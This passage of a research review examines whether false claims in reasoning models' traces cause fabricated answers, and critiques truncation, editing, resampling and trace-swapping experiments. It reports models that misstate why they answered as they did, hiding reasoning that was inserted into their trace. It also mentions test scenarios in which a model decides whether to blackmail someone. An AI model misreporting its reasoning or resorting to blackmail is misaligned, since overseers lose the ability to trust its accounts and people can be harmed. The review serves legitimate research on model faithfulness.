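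Zhao and colleagues found that longer thinking often has this effect. On SimpleQA, moving from the lowest to the highest effort raised the share of wrong answers by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Accuracy changed little for most models, so most of the additional wrong answers must have replaced abstentions. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers came from questions it had skipped at low effort. (That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. When a model is rarely right, nearly all its answers that aren't wrong are abstentions, so new errors will mostly replace abstentions wherever they fall.)

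Some models instead gave fewer wrong answers with more thinking. Grok-3 mini's rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA was 4.4 percentage points lower at high effort, but 93% of the errors it avoided became abstentions rather than correct answers. The result can also depend on which lengths of thinking a researcher compares. GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 82.4% with minimal thinking to 40.6% at low effort, then rose again at higher effort.

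Zhao and colleagues also give a formal reason why accuracy stays flat on obscure facts. Let A be the correct answer to a question, p the trained model, and R its response after any amount of thinking. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a given question,

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; p)

Thinking can only extract what the parameters already contain. The inequality limits how often the model can be right, but it doesn't determine what the model does when it lacks the fact, because the model can still abstain.

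In one experiment on questions that require hard-to-find documents, longer thinking helped GPT-5 mini only when it had a search tool. With search, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% and wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, nearly 20 times as much thinking left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

The traces suggest how false claims might be involved in fabricated answers. In one example, gpt-oss-20b was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of an AI society (the reference answer is 1993). At low reasoning effort, it considered several years, leaned towards 2012 and then answered that it didn't know. At high effort, it settled on 2005, wrote that it recalled seeing his name on the society's list for that year, and answered 2005. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

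They also report that the wrong answer first appears 17.2% of the way through the trace at high effort, compared with 45.7% at low effort. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared later when measured in tokens. The model does seem to write more text supporting the guess after making it at high effort. That text could have led the model to answer, or it could merely accompany a decision the model had already made.

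### Controls for a truncation test

Nobody appears to have met all the conditions for a clean comparison. Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources and found no comparison in which one intervention improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability while everything else stayed the same. They point out that the TriviaQA comparison used different prompts and sampling settings for the two modes, and that Zhao and colleagues' results depend on changes in how often the models attempt an answer.

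A convincing test would start from finished reasoning traces that contain a claim researchers have confirmed is false. They would make the model answer twice, once with the trace cut off just before the claim and once with it cut off just after. This test would need three controls.

The first is matched computation, in which researchers would add filler after each cut until the text is as long as the original trace. They should repeat the test with several kinds of filler, because the filler itself may affect the model's answers.

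The model should also stay in thinking mode, with the same prompt and sampling settings, and the thinking block should end the same way each time. An abrupt ending can cause errors by itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With a budget of 256 tokens, its thinking stopped after it had correctly moved her birth to 1958, and it answered Harold Macmillan instead of Harold Wilson, although the summary of its thinking contained no false claim. With 512 tokens, it finished the calculation and answered correctly. Researchers should therefore make the same cuts around true claims and measure how much those cuts change the error rate.

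The remaining control is to hold the attempt rate fixed, most simply by requiring an answer to every question. Removing the invitation to abstain isn't enough, because when Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini no invitation, it still declined 37% of the SimpleQA questions at low effort.

However, a false claim might do its harm by making the model confident enough to answer at all, and a forced-answer test would miss that. If gpt-oss-20b had been unable to abstain in the example above, it would probably have answered 2012 at low effort and 2005 at high effort. Both are wrong, so the test would find no effect, even if the invented memory of the list had caused the model to fabricate an answer instead of saying "I don't know". Researchers therefore need to run the test once with forced answers, to see whether the claim changes what the model answers, and once with abstention allowed, to see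 whether the claim changes the model's decision to answer.

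## Inserting and correcting claims in the trace

Cutting a trace changes both what the model writes and how much. Editing is more precise because the experimenter changes one claim, keeps the text before it and lets the model continue. It also comes closest to the definition of carry-over. Reasoning models recover from most false statements inserted into a maths solution, and correcting a false claim about an obscure fact seldom corrects the answer. Both results seem to count against carry-over, but the edits differ from a model's own mistakes in ways that could hide it.

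### Sufficient or necessary

The experimenter picks a factual claim in a finished trace, removes that sentence and everything after it, and writes a false or corrected version of the claim in its place. The model then continues the trace from there and gives a new answer. The experimenter should score separately whether the model accepted the edit, whether its later steps changed, and whether its answer changed.

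Suppose the question is which river flows through a composer's birthplace, and the experimenter inserts the wrong town into the model's reasoning. The model might accept the town and name its river. It might accept the town but still name the right river because it remembered the river directly. Or it might reject the town, try a different one, and name a third river. Counting only changed answers would treat the first and last cases alike, although the model based its answer on the inserted town only in the first.

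Inserting a false claim into a trace that has none tests whether the claim is sufficient to make the answer wrong. Correcting a false claim the model wrote itself tests whether the claim was necessary for the wrong answer. A claim can meet one condition without the other. If a trace contains two false claims and each is sufficient to produce the wrong answer, correcting only one leaves the answer wrong. A wrong birth year, on the other hand, may affect the answer only when the trace also gives a wrong age. Correcting the year would then fix the answer, but inserting the same wrong year into an otherwise accurate trace might have no effect, because the year conflicts with the correct age and the model detects the conflict.

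Inserting a false claim into the trace shows only what the claim can do once it is there. The hypothesis is about fabrications that models actually produce, so it matters more whether the false claim is necessary for the fabrication.

### Correcting claims about internet standards

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested whether false statements in the reasoning are necessary for fabricated answers. They used factual questions about RFCs ("Requests for Comments"), the numbered documents that define internet protocols. Each RFC has a fixed title and publication date, so answers are easy to check. DeepSeek-R1 answered each of 1,515 questions five times.

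The questions are grouped by how well the model answered them. One group contains 439 plain lookup questions, such as which document RFC 3866 replaced, that the model got wrong at least four times out of five. Another contains 484 "why" questions with three planted errors each, where at least four of the five answers failed to correct all three. The main control group contains 500 "why" questions without planted errors, which the model answered correctly all five times.

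RFC 3866, for example, is about language tags in a directory protocol, but in its trace the model recalled it as a change to email headers. The model also wrote out what it presented as the top search result, with the wrong title, and concluded that RFC 3866 had replaced nothing.

GPT-4o-mini, under human supervision, labelled the claims in each trace:

| Per trace | Correct answers (control) | Wrong answers, plain lookups | Wrong answers, planted errors |
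|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 36.77 | 52.66 | 38.67 |
| False claims | 0.25 | 6.73 | 7.01 |
| Share of claims that are false | 0.68% | 12.78% | 18.14% |
| Times the model re-examined its reasoning | 4.40 | 9.33 | 7.12 |

(Another row of the same data gives 0.73 false claims per control trace instead of 0.25, which would make the share about 2%.)

These gaps are large, but Lu and colleagues chose the groups by their answers, so the gaps don't show what caused the wrong answers. The questions also differ in kind. A trace for a question about a document number will naturally contain more wrong guesses at document numbers than a trace for a question about why a protocol works as it does.

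The labels show that the model can accept a false claim in its reasoning and still answer correctly. In the control traces, which led to correct answers, it made few false claims and accepted 74% of them. In the traces behind wrong lookups, it accepted 46%, corrected 42% and rejected the rest without replacing them.

Lu and colleagues edited 40 traces that had led to false answers and 30 that had not. OpenAI's o3 identified the first false sentence in each of the 40, and they kept only traces where it chose the same sentence five times in a row. Then o3 wrote a correction in the style of the trace, with fillers such as "Hmm...". They made three versions of each trace, with the correction just before the false sentence, at it, or some distance after it. A distilled version of R1 with 14 billion parameters wrote the rest of each trace. They inserted a false claim written by hand into each of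 the other 30 traces. Two experts scored each of the 150 edited traces.

The model accepted 71.83% of edits, but only 22.5% of the hallucinated outcomes were reversed. The ratio of these figures, 31%, is not a reliable estimate of how many accepted corrections worked, because the two percentages don't seem to share a denominator. The 22.5% fits 9 of 40 traces or 27 of 120 edits. The 71.83% fits no whole number out of 40, 70, 120 or 150, so it is probably an average of rates from groups of different sizes, and it may include the falsehoods planted in clean traces. Some answers may also have become correct even though the model rejected the correction. If the 22.5% does mean 9 of 40, its 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 38%.

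The 22.5% rate could understate the harm done by the first false claim. The traces behind false answers contained about seven false claims on average, and the experiment corrected only one. Reviewers also counted a hallucination as persistent if the new answer contained any factual error. Where the question itself included three planted errors, those errors remained after the edit. In one case, the model accepted the correction and dropped a wrong claim because of it, but it kept another error, so its new answer was better but still wrong.

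The rate may also overstate the correction's effect. Lu and colleagues describe no control in which the same 14B model continued the same trace from the same point without an edit. Some answers would have changed anyway, because a different model was now writing. Given how they chose the lookup group, even R1 could have answered a question in it correctly one time in five. If unedited continuations had been right 15% of the time, the corrections would have added only 7.5 percentage points.

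Edits made early in the trace changed more of the reasoning that followed than edits made late. A model may become harder to correct as the trace goes on, but two other differences could also explain the result. A correction inserted before the first false sentence removes that sentence from the text, while one inserted after leaves it there. An early cut also removes more of the original reasoning, so the model has to generate more new reasoning. An experimenter could separate the effect of position from these differences by always replacing the false sentence itself, using some traces where it comes early and others where it comes late.

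Reviewers judged whether the edited trace logically supported the new answer. It did in 80% of cases for the plain lookups and 48.33% for questions with planted errors. This mismatch between trace and answer may be the most informative result, because correcting a trace can do little to improve an answer that doesn't follow from it.

The false claims inserted into clean traces had mixed effects. In one case the model accepted the claim, made further errors based on it and repeated it in the answer. In another it accepted the claim but dropped it a few steps later, and in a third it rejected the claim at once.

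### Planting false facts in maths solutions

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran a much larger test of sufficiency in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took 600 competition maths problems that all nine of their open-weight models had solved, and cut each model's trace at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of its length. At each cut they replaced the last step with one of several kinds of text, then sampled eight continuations from the model that had written the trace. They repeated this with 231 science problems and 326 logic problems.

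One kind of inserted text was a false fact that another model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote to fit the problem. In a puzzle about putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number, the inserted sentence claimed that doing so always gives 10 more than multiplying the number by 9. A distilled 14B version of R1 continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the equation in the problem.

A model is "majority-robust" on a problem if at least five of its eight new answers are right. By this measure, most models were close to perfect after a false fact was inserted in the trace, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Edits early in the trace did more harm than late ones.

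The majority rule can hide a moderate effect. If a model's chance of a right answer fell from 100% to 80% on every problem, it would still get at least five of eight answers right on 94% of problems. Von Recum and colleagues also measured how often all eight answers were right, a score that the same fall would reduce to 17%. They report that this measure supports the same conclusion.

Recovery made the traces longer. After a false fact, seven of the nine models wrote 11 to 21% more than in the original trace, not counting the inserted text. After a correct step written by another model, the same seven wrote at most 9% more, so the falsehood itself caused some of the extra reasoning. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote almost five times as much after a false fact, but it did the same after a correct step, so the falsehood can't explain that increase.

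The experiment is good evidence that inserting a false statement is rarely enough to make a model give a wrong answer when it can work out the right one. It is weaker evidence about fabrication. A model can test a false statement about multiplication by trying a number, and it can always reread the problem, but it can't use the trace or the question to check an RFC title it has recalled wrongly. Von Recum and colleagues also kept only problems that every model had solved, which excluded the hard questions where fabricated answers are most common.

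This difference may also explain why doubt seems to help in one experiment and accompany failure in the other. In the maths traces, about 15% of sentences ordinarily expressed doubt about what came before. The share jumped after an intervention, fell back within about five sentences, and was slightly higher in traces that reached the right answer. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, wrong lookups contained more than twice as many words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" as the controls. Doubt is useful if it leads to a check that works, but without one the model may just reconsider and settle on another guess.

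### Injected intentions

Other kinds of inserted sentence change most answers. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 questions where one item, such as Einstein, nearly always appeared in the answer. They then inserted an instruction to leave that item out into the model's thinking block.

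The "extreme" version of the sentence gave a hostile reason, such as hating humans, and the "plausible" version gave a mild one, such as pseudoscientific groups having misused Einstein's name. Each model answered each question 100 times per condition. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the expected item still appeared.

| Model | No insertion | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
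| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 |

These results show that the trace can affect the answer. But Hao and colleagues inserted a decision about the answer, such as "I should avoid Einstein", which leaves the model little to reason about. They did not insert a false fact from which it might draw a wrong conclusion. The lists are also matters of opinion, so leaving Einstein out isn't a factual error for the model to correct. The closest equivalent in a factual trace would be a sentence such as "So the answer is 2005", which audits of false claims leave out.

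Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left the item out. After an extreme reason, the models acknowledged it in only 1.0 to 17.9% of replies, depending on the model. After a plausible one the range was 14.2 to 70.9%. In many of the other replies, the model made up a different reason, for example that it had preferred scientists from a variety of fields. These are fabrications that carry-over can't explain, because the trace contained the real reason and the model gave a false one anyway. (The exact rates are uncertain. In one place Hao and colleagues describe putting this question only to answers that omitted the item, and in another to all 30,000 answers. The larger set would include many DeepSeek-R1 answers that had mentioned the item after all.)

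### Adding one true fact at a time

Most traces with a false answer contain several errors, so the effect of supplying only some of the correct facts matters. In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (2026) argues that a single correct fact can make things worse. Lathkar tested Claude Sonnet on 160 questions from the MuSiQue benchmark, each requiring three linked facts. The model answered from passages retrieved by a search system, and Lathkar added none, one, two or all three of the correct intermediate answers to the prompt.

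The outcome measure, "parametric hallucination confidence" or PHC, combines two things. One is how confident the answer sounds, based on how few hedging phrases and how many names it contains. The other is a yes-or-no label for each question. The label is "yes" if a more elaborate system, which searches a graph of linked facts, had answered the question better than the ordinary one. PHC is the AUC of the first as a predictor of the second:

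PHC = P(the answer to a random "yes" question sounds more confident than the answer to a random "no" question)

PHC values above 0.5 mean that the model sounds more confident on the questions where the ordinary system did worse than the elaborate one. PHC was 0.613 with no added facts, 0.656 with one, 0.595 with two and 0.536 with three. Lathkar interprets the rise at one fact as the model committing to a line of reasoning and confidently making up the rest.

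But PHC isn't a rate of false answers, although Lathkar describes it as one. The labels stayed fixed when the facts were added, so an answer that became correct kept its old label. If the first added fact turned hesitant wrong answers into confident right ones on some of the "yes" questions, PHC would go up while the model fabricated less. A count of confident wrong answers at each step would show whether fabrication rose or fell.

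The rise is also small for the size of the sample. If the 160 questions were split evenly between the two labels, the standard error of a single PHC value would be about 0.044, roughly as large as the change from 0.613 to 0.656. Comparing the same questions across conditions could reduce that error, but the reported significance tests compare each value with 0.5, not with the previous value. The pattern also varied between models. PHC peaked at two facts for Claude Haiku and didn't rise at one fact for Llama-3.1-8B.

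The experiment added facts to the prompt, so it doesn't test editing a reasoning trace, but its design could be adapted to do so. Experimenters could correct one, two or three of a trace's false claims and count wrong answers and abstentions each time. If wrong answers fell only after the last correction, that would help explain why Lu and colleagues' single corrections so rarely worked.

### Foreign sentences, leaked answers and returning errors

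In all of the trace edits above, someone other than the tested model wrote the inserted sentence. The text may therefore not be on-policy, meaning that the model would be unlikely to write it at that point. If the sentence looks out of place, the model may reject it, which makes carry-over look weaker than it is for the model's own errors. If the sentence is blunter than anything the model would write, as with Hao and colleagues' extreme reasons, the model may follow it more readily than an ordinary mistake, which makes carry-over look stronger.

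Changing only the style of a trace can change the outcome. Von Recum and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct paraphrase the trace up to the cut while keeping its content. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% to 7%, and the models' accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other intervention, including inserting false facts. When the paraphrase came early, four of the models also wrote traces about 60% shorter. Replacing a hesitant false claim with a confident true one therefore changes both the truth of the claim and the style of the trace.

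A matched control would solve this problem. The same outside writer would insert a true sentence in one copy of the trace and a false sentence of the same length and tone in another. Von Recum and colleagues came close to this when they inserted correct steps written by another model. The models did about as well after those steps as after false facts. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, an equivalent control would have had o3 rewrite the false claim in its own words without correcting it.

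Corrections may also give the answer away. Suppose a trace states the wrong title for an RFC, and the experimenter corrects the title and adds the number of the document that the RFC replaced. If the model now answers correctly, it may have copied the number. Even the correct title alone might cue a fact that the model couldn't otherwise produce. In either case, the correction helped by adding information, and the false claim may have done no harm.

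An experimenter can separate the effect of removing the false claim from the effect of supplying the truth by replacing the claim with an admission of ignorance, such as "I don't remember the title". Suppose the model answers falsely 80% of the time after its own false claim, 74% after the admission and 50% after the correction. Removing the false claim then accounts for 6 percentage points of the drop, and the information in the correction accounts for the other 24. An admission may also prompt the model to abstain, so the experimenter needs to count abstentions separately, as in the truncation tests.

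Finally, the model may write the same false claim again a few sentences later. The edit doesn't change the model's parameters, so whatever made it get the RFC's title wrong can do so again. The claim is then absent only briefly, and an unchanged answer doesn't show whether it was necessary. This would make a null result especially likely when the model's parameters strongly favor the falsehood.

### Resampling the model's own sentences

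Researchers can have the model produce a replacement instead of writing one themselves. Bogdan and colleagues used this method in *Thought Anchors* (2025) to find which sentences in a trace matter most. They restarted the trace many times just before a given sentence and examined how the final answers varied with what the model wrote there.

*Thought Branches* (2025), a later work on the same method, defines the importance of sentence number i as

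importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(answer | resampled sentence differs in meaning from Sᵢ) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the answers are distributed the same way with and without the sentence. A resampled sentence counts as different if its similarity in meaning to the original, measured numerically, is below the median.

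For example, suppose that 60% of answers are false when the original sentence is present and 35% when the model writes something different. The importance is

0.35 × ln(0.35/0.60) + 0.65 × ln(0.65/0.40) ≈ 0.13

This number has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the sentence made the answers better or worse. The plain difference of 25 percentage points is more useful for studying fabrication.

*Thought Anchors* found that, in an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, sentences that plan or express uncertainty had more influence than sentences that recall a fact or calculate. This fits with the weak effect of planted facts in von Recum and colleagues' experiment. But a recalled fact in maths is often a formula that other steps can confirm, so the result may not hold when the answer depends on one remembered name. The method also can't test some sentences well, because the model writes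 nearly the same thing each time it regenerates them.

*Thought Branches* compared resampling with hand-written edits in scenarios where a model must decide whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. The hand-written edits had almost no effect, while resampled sentences had a larger effect. If the same is true of factual claims, experiments with inserted text will underestimate how much false claims in the reasoning affect the answer.

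The work also addresses errors that return after an edit. It defines a sentence's "resilience" as the number of times a researcher has to intervene before its content stops reappearing later in the trace. A second version of the importance measure compares the original answers with those from traces where the content is absent throughout. This tests necessity more fairly than a single edit does, but it introduces a selection problem. Traces in which a false claim never returns may be the ones where the model took a better route for other reasons and would have ended in better answers anyway.

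It is unclear whether anyone has applied resampling to factual fabrication. The test proposed earlier would do so by comparing continuations in which the model itself generates a false claim with continuations in which it generates the true one. The test would suit claims that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

Resampling works less well for facts the model rarely gets right. If the correct version appears in 2% of resamples, the researcher needs about 5,000 of them to collect 100. If it never appears, no on-policy correction exists, and any true sentence inserted there must come from outside the model and will add information the model lacked. If the model sometimes writes that it doesn't remember the fact, the researcher can still use those resamples. Comparing them with resamples that make the false claim would test whether the claim is necessary for the fabricated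 answer, without inserting outside text or leaking the correct answer.

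## Giving one model's trace to another

Editing and truncating a trace compare answers from the same model, so they can't detect a habit stored in its parameters. A crossover also changes the model. Two models each write a trace for the same question, then each answers once with its own trace and once with the other's. Researchers have passed traces between models in several recent studies but measured accuracy or agreement. No published study appears to have used a crossover to measure fabrication.

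### Four combinations of trace and writer

The two models should come from the same base model. Developers train one of them to reason with an outcome-only reward (the "reasoning model") and give the other, its sibling, different training. To swap traces, a researcher pastes one model's trace into the other's thinking block, closes the block and lets the model write only the answer. Suppose the rates of fabricated answers come out like this:

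| Answer written by | After the reasoning model's trace | After the sibling's trace |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 40% | 28% |
| Sibling | 32% | 20% |

In ordinary use, each model follows its own trace, so a simple comparison would show a fabrication rate of 40% for the reasoning model and 20% for its sibling. The crossover separates the trace's contribution to this gap from the writer's. Replacing the reasoning model's trace with its sibling's lowers fabrication by 12 points, whichever model writes the answer. Keeping the trace and changing the writer lowers it by 8 points, so those 8 points must come from something outside the trace.

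The 8 points include the effect of every difference between the models that acts after the trace ends, such as what they know and how readily they guess, so they aren't necessarily due to a learned habit. A writer may also disregard the trace. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) calls this "think-answer mismatch", where a model's answer doesn't agree with its own reasoning. To isolate the habit, the sibling would need the same training as the reasoning model plus a penalty on false trace statements. An ordinary chat model from the same base would differ in too many other ways.

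The 12 points also don't measure only the effect of false statements, because whole traces differ in length and in how many useful facts they contain. A habit can also act while the model is still writing the trace. If outcome-only training teaches a model to settle on a guess, the guess will usually appear in the trace, and its effect will count as part of the trace's effect in the crossover. The writer's 8 points therefore include only the effect a habit has after the trace is finished.

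The effects may not add up so neatly. Suppose the sibling fabricates in 22% of answers after the reasoning model's trace, instead of 32%, and the other three rates stay the same. The trace now makes a difference of 12 points to the reasoning model but only 2 to the sibling. The interaction is the difference between the two:

(40 − 28) − (22 − 20) = 10 points

This could happen if the sibling checked the claims in a trace and the reasoning model accepted them. The way the 20-point gap divides would then depend on the order of the changes. Changing the trace first attributes 12 points to the trace and 8 to the writer, while changing the writer first attributes 18 to the writer and 2 to the trace. Researchers should report all four rates, because an average would hide this difference.

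A negative interaction may mean that reading another model's trace itself raises the fabrication rate. If any trace from another model added 5 points to the rates in the table, 28% would become 33% and 32% would become 37%. The interaction would then be (40 − 33) − (37 − 20) = −10. The average effects of trace and writer would still be 12 and 8 points, because both models are affected equally. But if only the sibling were affected, and its rate rose from 32% to 42%, the average trace effect would grow to 17 points and the writer effect would shrink to 3.

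Interactions are also harder to measure. With 1,000 independent answers in each cell of the table, the standard error is about 1.4 points for the average effects and 2.9 for the interaction.

### Swaps scored by accuracy

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) came closest to the full design in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* Five open models answered after one another's traces on 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which asks for a clinical value worked out from a patient's notes. A separate model first removed any statement of the answer from the traces. For two of the five, the shares of correct answers were:

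| Answer written by | After OpenThinker's trace | After gpt-oss's trace | With no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 24% | 44% | 18% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26% | 43% | 45% |

Changing the trace shifts scores by 17 to 20 points here, while changing the model that writes the answer has hardly any effect. OpenThinker's trace also lowered gpt-oss-20b's score by 19 points compared with having no trace, which is good evidence that a poor trace can make a model get questions wrong that it would otherwise get right.

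Other pairs look different. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 14% right after its own trace and 31% after one from DAPO-Qwen-32B. The larger model got 34% and 41% after the same two traces. In this pair the writer matters at least as much as the trace, and the weaker writer depends on the trace more. (Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 5 points.)

The models also agreed with each other more often when they shared a trace. Agreement on MedCalc-Bench rose from 25% to 66%, and some of the shared answers were wrong. A wrong calculation isn't necessarily a fabrication, and the outcome measure doesn't separate wrong answers from refusals to answer.

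Pal and colleagues also ran half of a crossover between versions of the same model. They trained two small models with GRPO on MedCalc-Bench, then gave traces from before and after the training to the same five models. Llama-3.2-3B's own accuracy rose from 12% to 45%, and the five models' accuracy with its traces rose from 25% to 44%, so much of its gain was in the traces. A distilled R1 with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 11% to 18% by itself, but the five models' accuracy with its traces did not improve (30% before, 29% after). Its gain may lie outside the trace, or may partly be noise, since each of its own scores has a margin of error of 3 or 4 points.

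The distilled model's new traces raised agreement among the five models from 11% of answers to 39%. Their accuracy was 29%, so at least 10 points of that agreement must have been on wrong answers. To complete the crossover, the trained and untrained versions would each have to answer after being given the other's traces.

A suitable pair of models for measuring fabrication may already exist. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools, once with a thinking step before it acted and once without. On tasks where the model had no suitable tool, its rate of "tool hallucination" was 34.8% before training, 41.4% after training without thinking and 90.2% after training with it. The 49-point gap between the trained versions could come from the trace the model has just written or from what it learned while training with traces. Giving those traces to the version trained without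 thinking would help separate these explanations. The reverse swap isn't possible because that version writes no traces of its own.

### Traces that already state the answer

A trace often ends with an answer that a second model can copy. If it does, the trace will appear to completely determine the second model's answer, even if the earlier reasoning had little influence.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, show how much the ending can matter. They gave seven open reasoning models one another's traces on ambiguous language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. They then calculated how much of the variance in accuracy came from the source of the trace and how much from the model that answered. (In the invented crossover above, without the interaction, the trace's share would be 12² / (12² + 8²), or 69%.)

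Complete traces explained about 99% of the variance on all three sets of questions. With the last tenth missing, they explained between 44% and 84%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the explicit conclusion at the end accounts for the drop. A share of the variance also doesn't measure the size of an effect. On one of the sets, the models' accuracies after their own traces ranged only from 61% to 69%, so the trace explained nearly all of a fairly small difference.

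The same experiment gives a reason to expect the answering model to have a larger effect on fabrication. The answering model, rather than the trace, explained 68 to 83% of the variance in how closely the option probabilities matched human opinion. If this holds for factual questions, the trace may supply the answer while the answering model determines whether confidence is high enough to give it. Swaps scored by accuracy would largely miss this effect of the answering model.

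*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four weaker models on traces from three stronger ones. With complete traces, the weaker models came within 0.2 percentage points of the stronger ones on competition maths and within 0.5 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge. The researchers then revealed each trace in ten stages. When the weaker model had to answer at once, 94.5% of its first correct answers in maths came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer, but when it could keep reasoning, 88% came before that point.

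The pattern was different on MMLU-Pro. When models were forced to answer partway through a trace, 64.4% of their first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer. The weaker models also differed from one another even without a trace. Questions that invite fabrication are probably more like MMLU-Pro questions than competition maths, because the model writing the answer can use what it learned in training.

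Copying can also spread false answers. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), models often cited the relevant evidence but still followed a wrong answer in another model's message. Asking them to reason step by step did not reliably prevent this. The study tested messages between models rather than text in a thinking block, but a wrong answer stated in a trace could have the same effect.

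To keep a model from copying the answer stated in a trace, researchers can delete statements of the answer, as Pal and colleagues did. Cutting both traces before an answer first appears would also remove later text that only justifies that answer. Comparing the results with and without the stated answer would show how much of the trace effect is copying.

### One model in two states

Researchers can also keep the text fixed and change what writes the answer by switching a single model's thinking on or off. Gekhman and colleagues gave Gemini-2.5-Flash the fact lists from their audit in both modes. With thinking off, as described earlier, the list was part of the prompt, and with thinking on, it replaced the trace.

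With thinking on, the model again did considerably better over repeated tries when given the lists than when given filler of similar length. It also did better than with thinking off, and on EntityQuestions the lists matched full thinking with far less text. Even with thinking off, the model correctly named the tenth king of Nepal when given a list of the first nine. When given filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

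So the helpful effect of a trace's content carries over, and the same facts can have different effects in two modes of one model. A crossover should therefore use the same mode and put the trace in the same place, whichever model wrote it. The lists contained whatever the trace had claimed, true or false, and Gekhman and colleagues did not compare accurate lists with inaccurate ones. Doing so would be a simple test of carry-over, with the matched filler still as the control.

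Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, keep the whole trace and alter the model's internal state. At the last token of the trace they take the activations h from the model's penultimate layer, add small random noise δ, and let the model write an answer from there. They define the stability of the original answer as

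α = P(answer from h + δ agrees with the original answer)

The researchers add noise after the model has processed the whole trace but before it starts the answer, because earlier noise would change the reasoning itself and later noise would mostly change the wording. They expect false answers to be less stable than true ones. They use the changed and unchanged answers to train a small network that helps a detector recognize false answers. The detection score was 86.64% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

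The method shows that an answer can change while every word of the trace stays the same. But random noise is a poor substitute for a difference in training, and an unstable state may result from a trace that goes back and forth between two answers. A closer test would replace the model's state at the end of the trace with its sibling's state at the same point. This should be possible because models from the same base usually have the same architecture, although training may have made their activations less compatible.

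### Style, knowledge and hidden traces

A swapped trace is off-policy for the model that receives it, and its style may affect the answer as much as its claims do. *CoT-X* (2025) tested 64 pairings of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models on Japanese medical licensing questions. Transfer was most reliable within a model family, but it also worked across families once the researchers compressed the traces into a more uniform form. Differences in style should cause fewer problems between sibling models than between unrelated ones, though reinforcement learning can still change how a model writes.

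Researchers can check for these problems by giving each model helpful foreign traces as well as misleading ones. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tests 15 open-weight models both ways, measuring how well they recover from misleading text and how well they use good guidance. A model that ignores all foreign text would seem resistant to false claims, but it would also fail to benefit from true ones.

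Other controls test whether the content of the trace matters. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) replaces a model's trace with one of similar length that the same model wrote for another question. In every model tested, the original answer became less probable on average. The trace therefore cannot serve only as extra computation, but a trace about the wrong question may also mislead the model.

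*The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) uses a more complete set of controls to test diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually filling in a masked passage. It transplants reasoning from a run that saw correct evidence into one that saw false evidence, and the reverse. It also transplants the same words in scrambled order, or only masks. Comparing the intact and scrambled versions separates the effect of what the reasoning states from the effect of its vocabulary. The paper also counts how often the model gives the false answer supported by the evidence in the run that supplied the reasoning. A crossover test for fabrication could use the same measure, because it connects a false answer to a specific trace better than a general error rate does.

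Differences in knowledge are harder to remove. *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026) warns that accuracy after a swap depends on both the quality of the trace and the ability of the model that receives it. Models that share a base can still differ in knowledge. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* reports that Llama-3.1-8B answered 63.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly, while a version trained on R1's reasoning traces answered 47.2% correctly. If that version fabricated more after a fixed trace, the cause might be that it knows less. Researchers could limit the test to questions that both models answer equally well without a trace, or to facts too recent for either to know.

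Crossovers are mostly impossible with closed models because they require the full trace from one model and permission to put text into the other's thinking block. A summary can't replace the full trace because, as Yu and colleagues point out, it can't show what happened in the steps it leaves out, so a clean summary may come from a trace with false claims. Pasting the trace into the prompt would make the test possible, but the model would then treat it as something the user wrote.

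## Penalizing false trace statements during training

Cutting, editing and swapping traces all test finished models. The hypothesis is about what training does to a model, so a more direct test is to penalize false trace statements during training and see whether the model fabricates less. Three groups of researchers have trained models in roughly this way. Their full methods usually beat outcome-only training, but when they examined the components separately, the penalty itself seemed to contribute little to the improvement.

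### One checkpoint, two rewards

The researcher trains two copies of one checkpoint, a saved set of model parameters, on the same questions and with the same number of sampled responses. One copy receives an outcome-only reward, and the other receives the same reward plus a step-level penalty. Both then answer new questions. The researcher separately counts false statements in the traces, fabrications in the answers, and abstentions.

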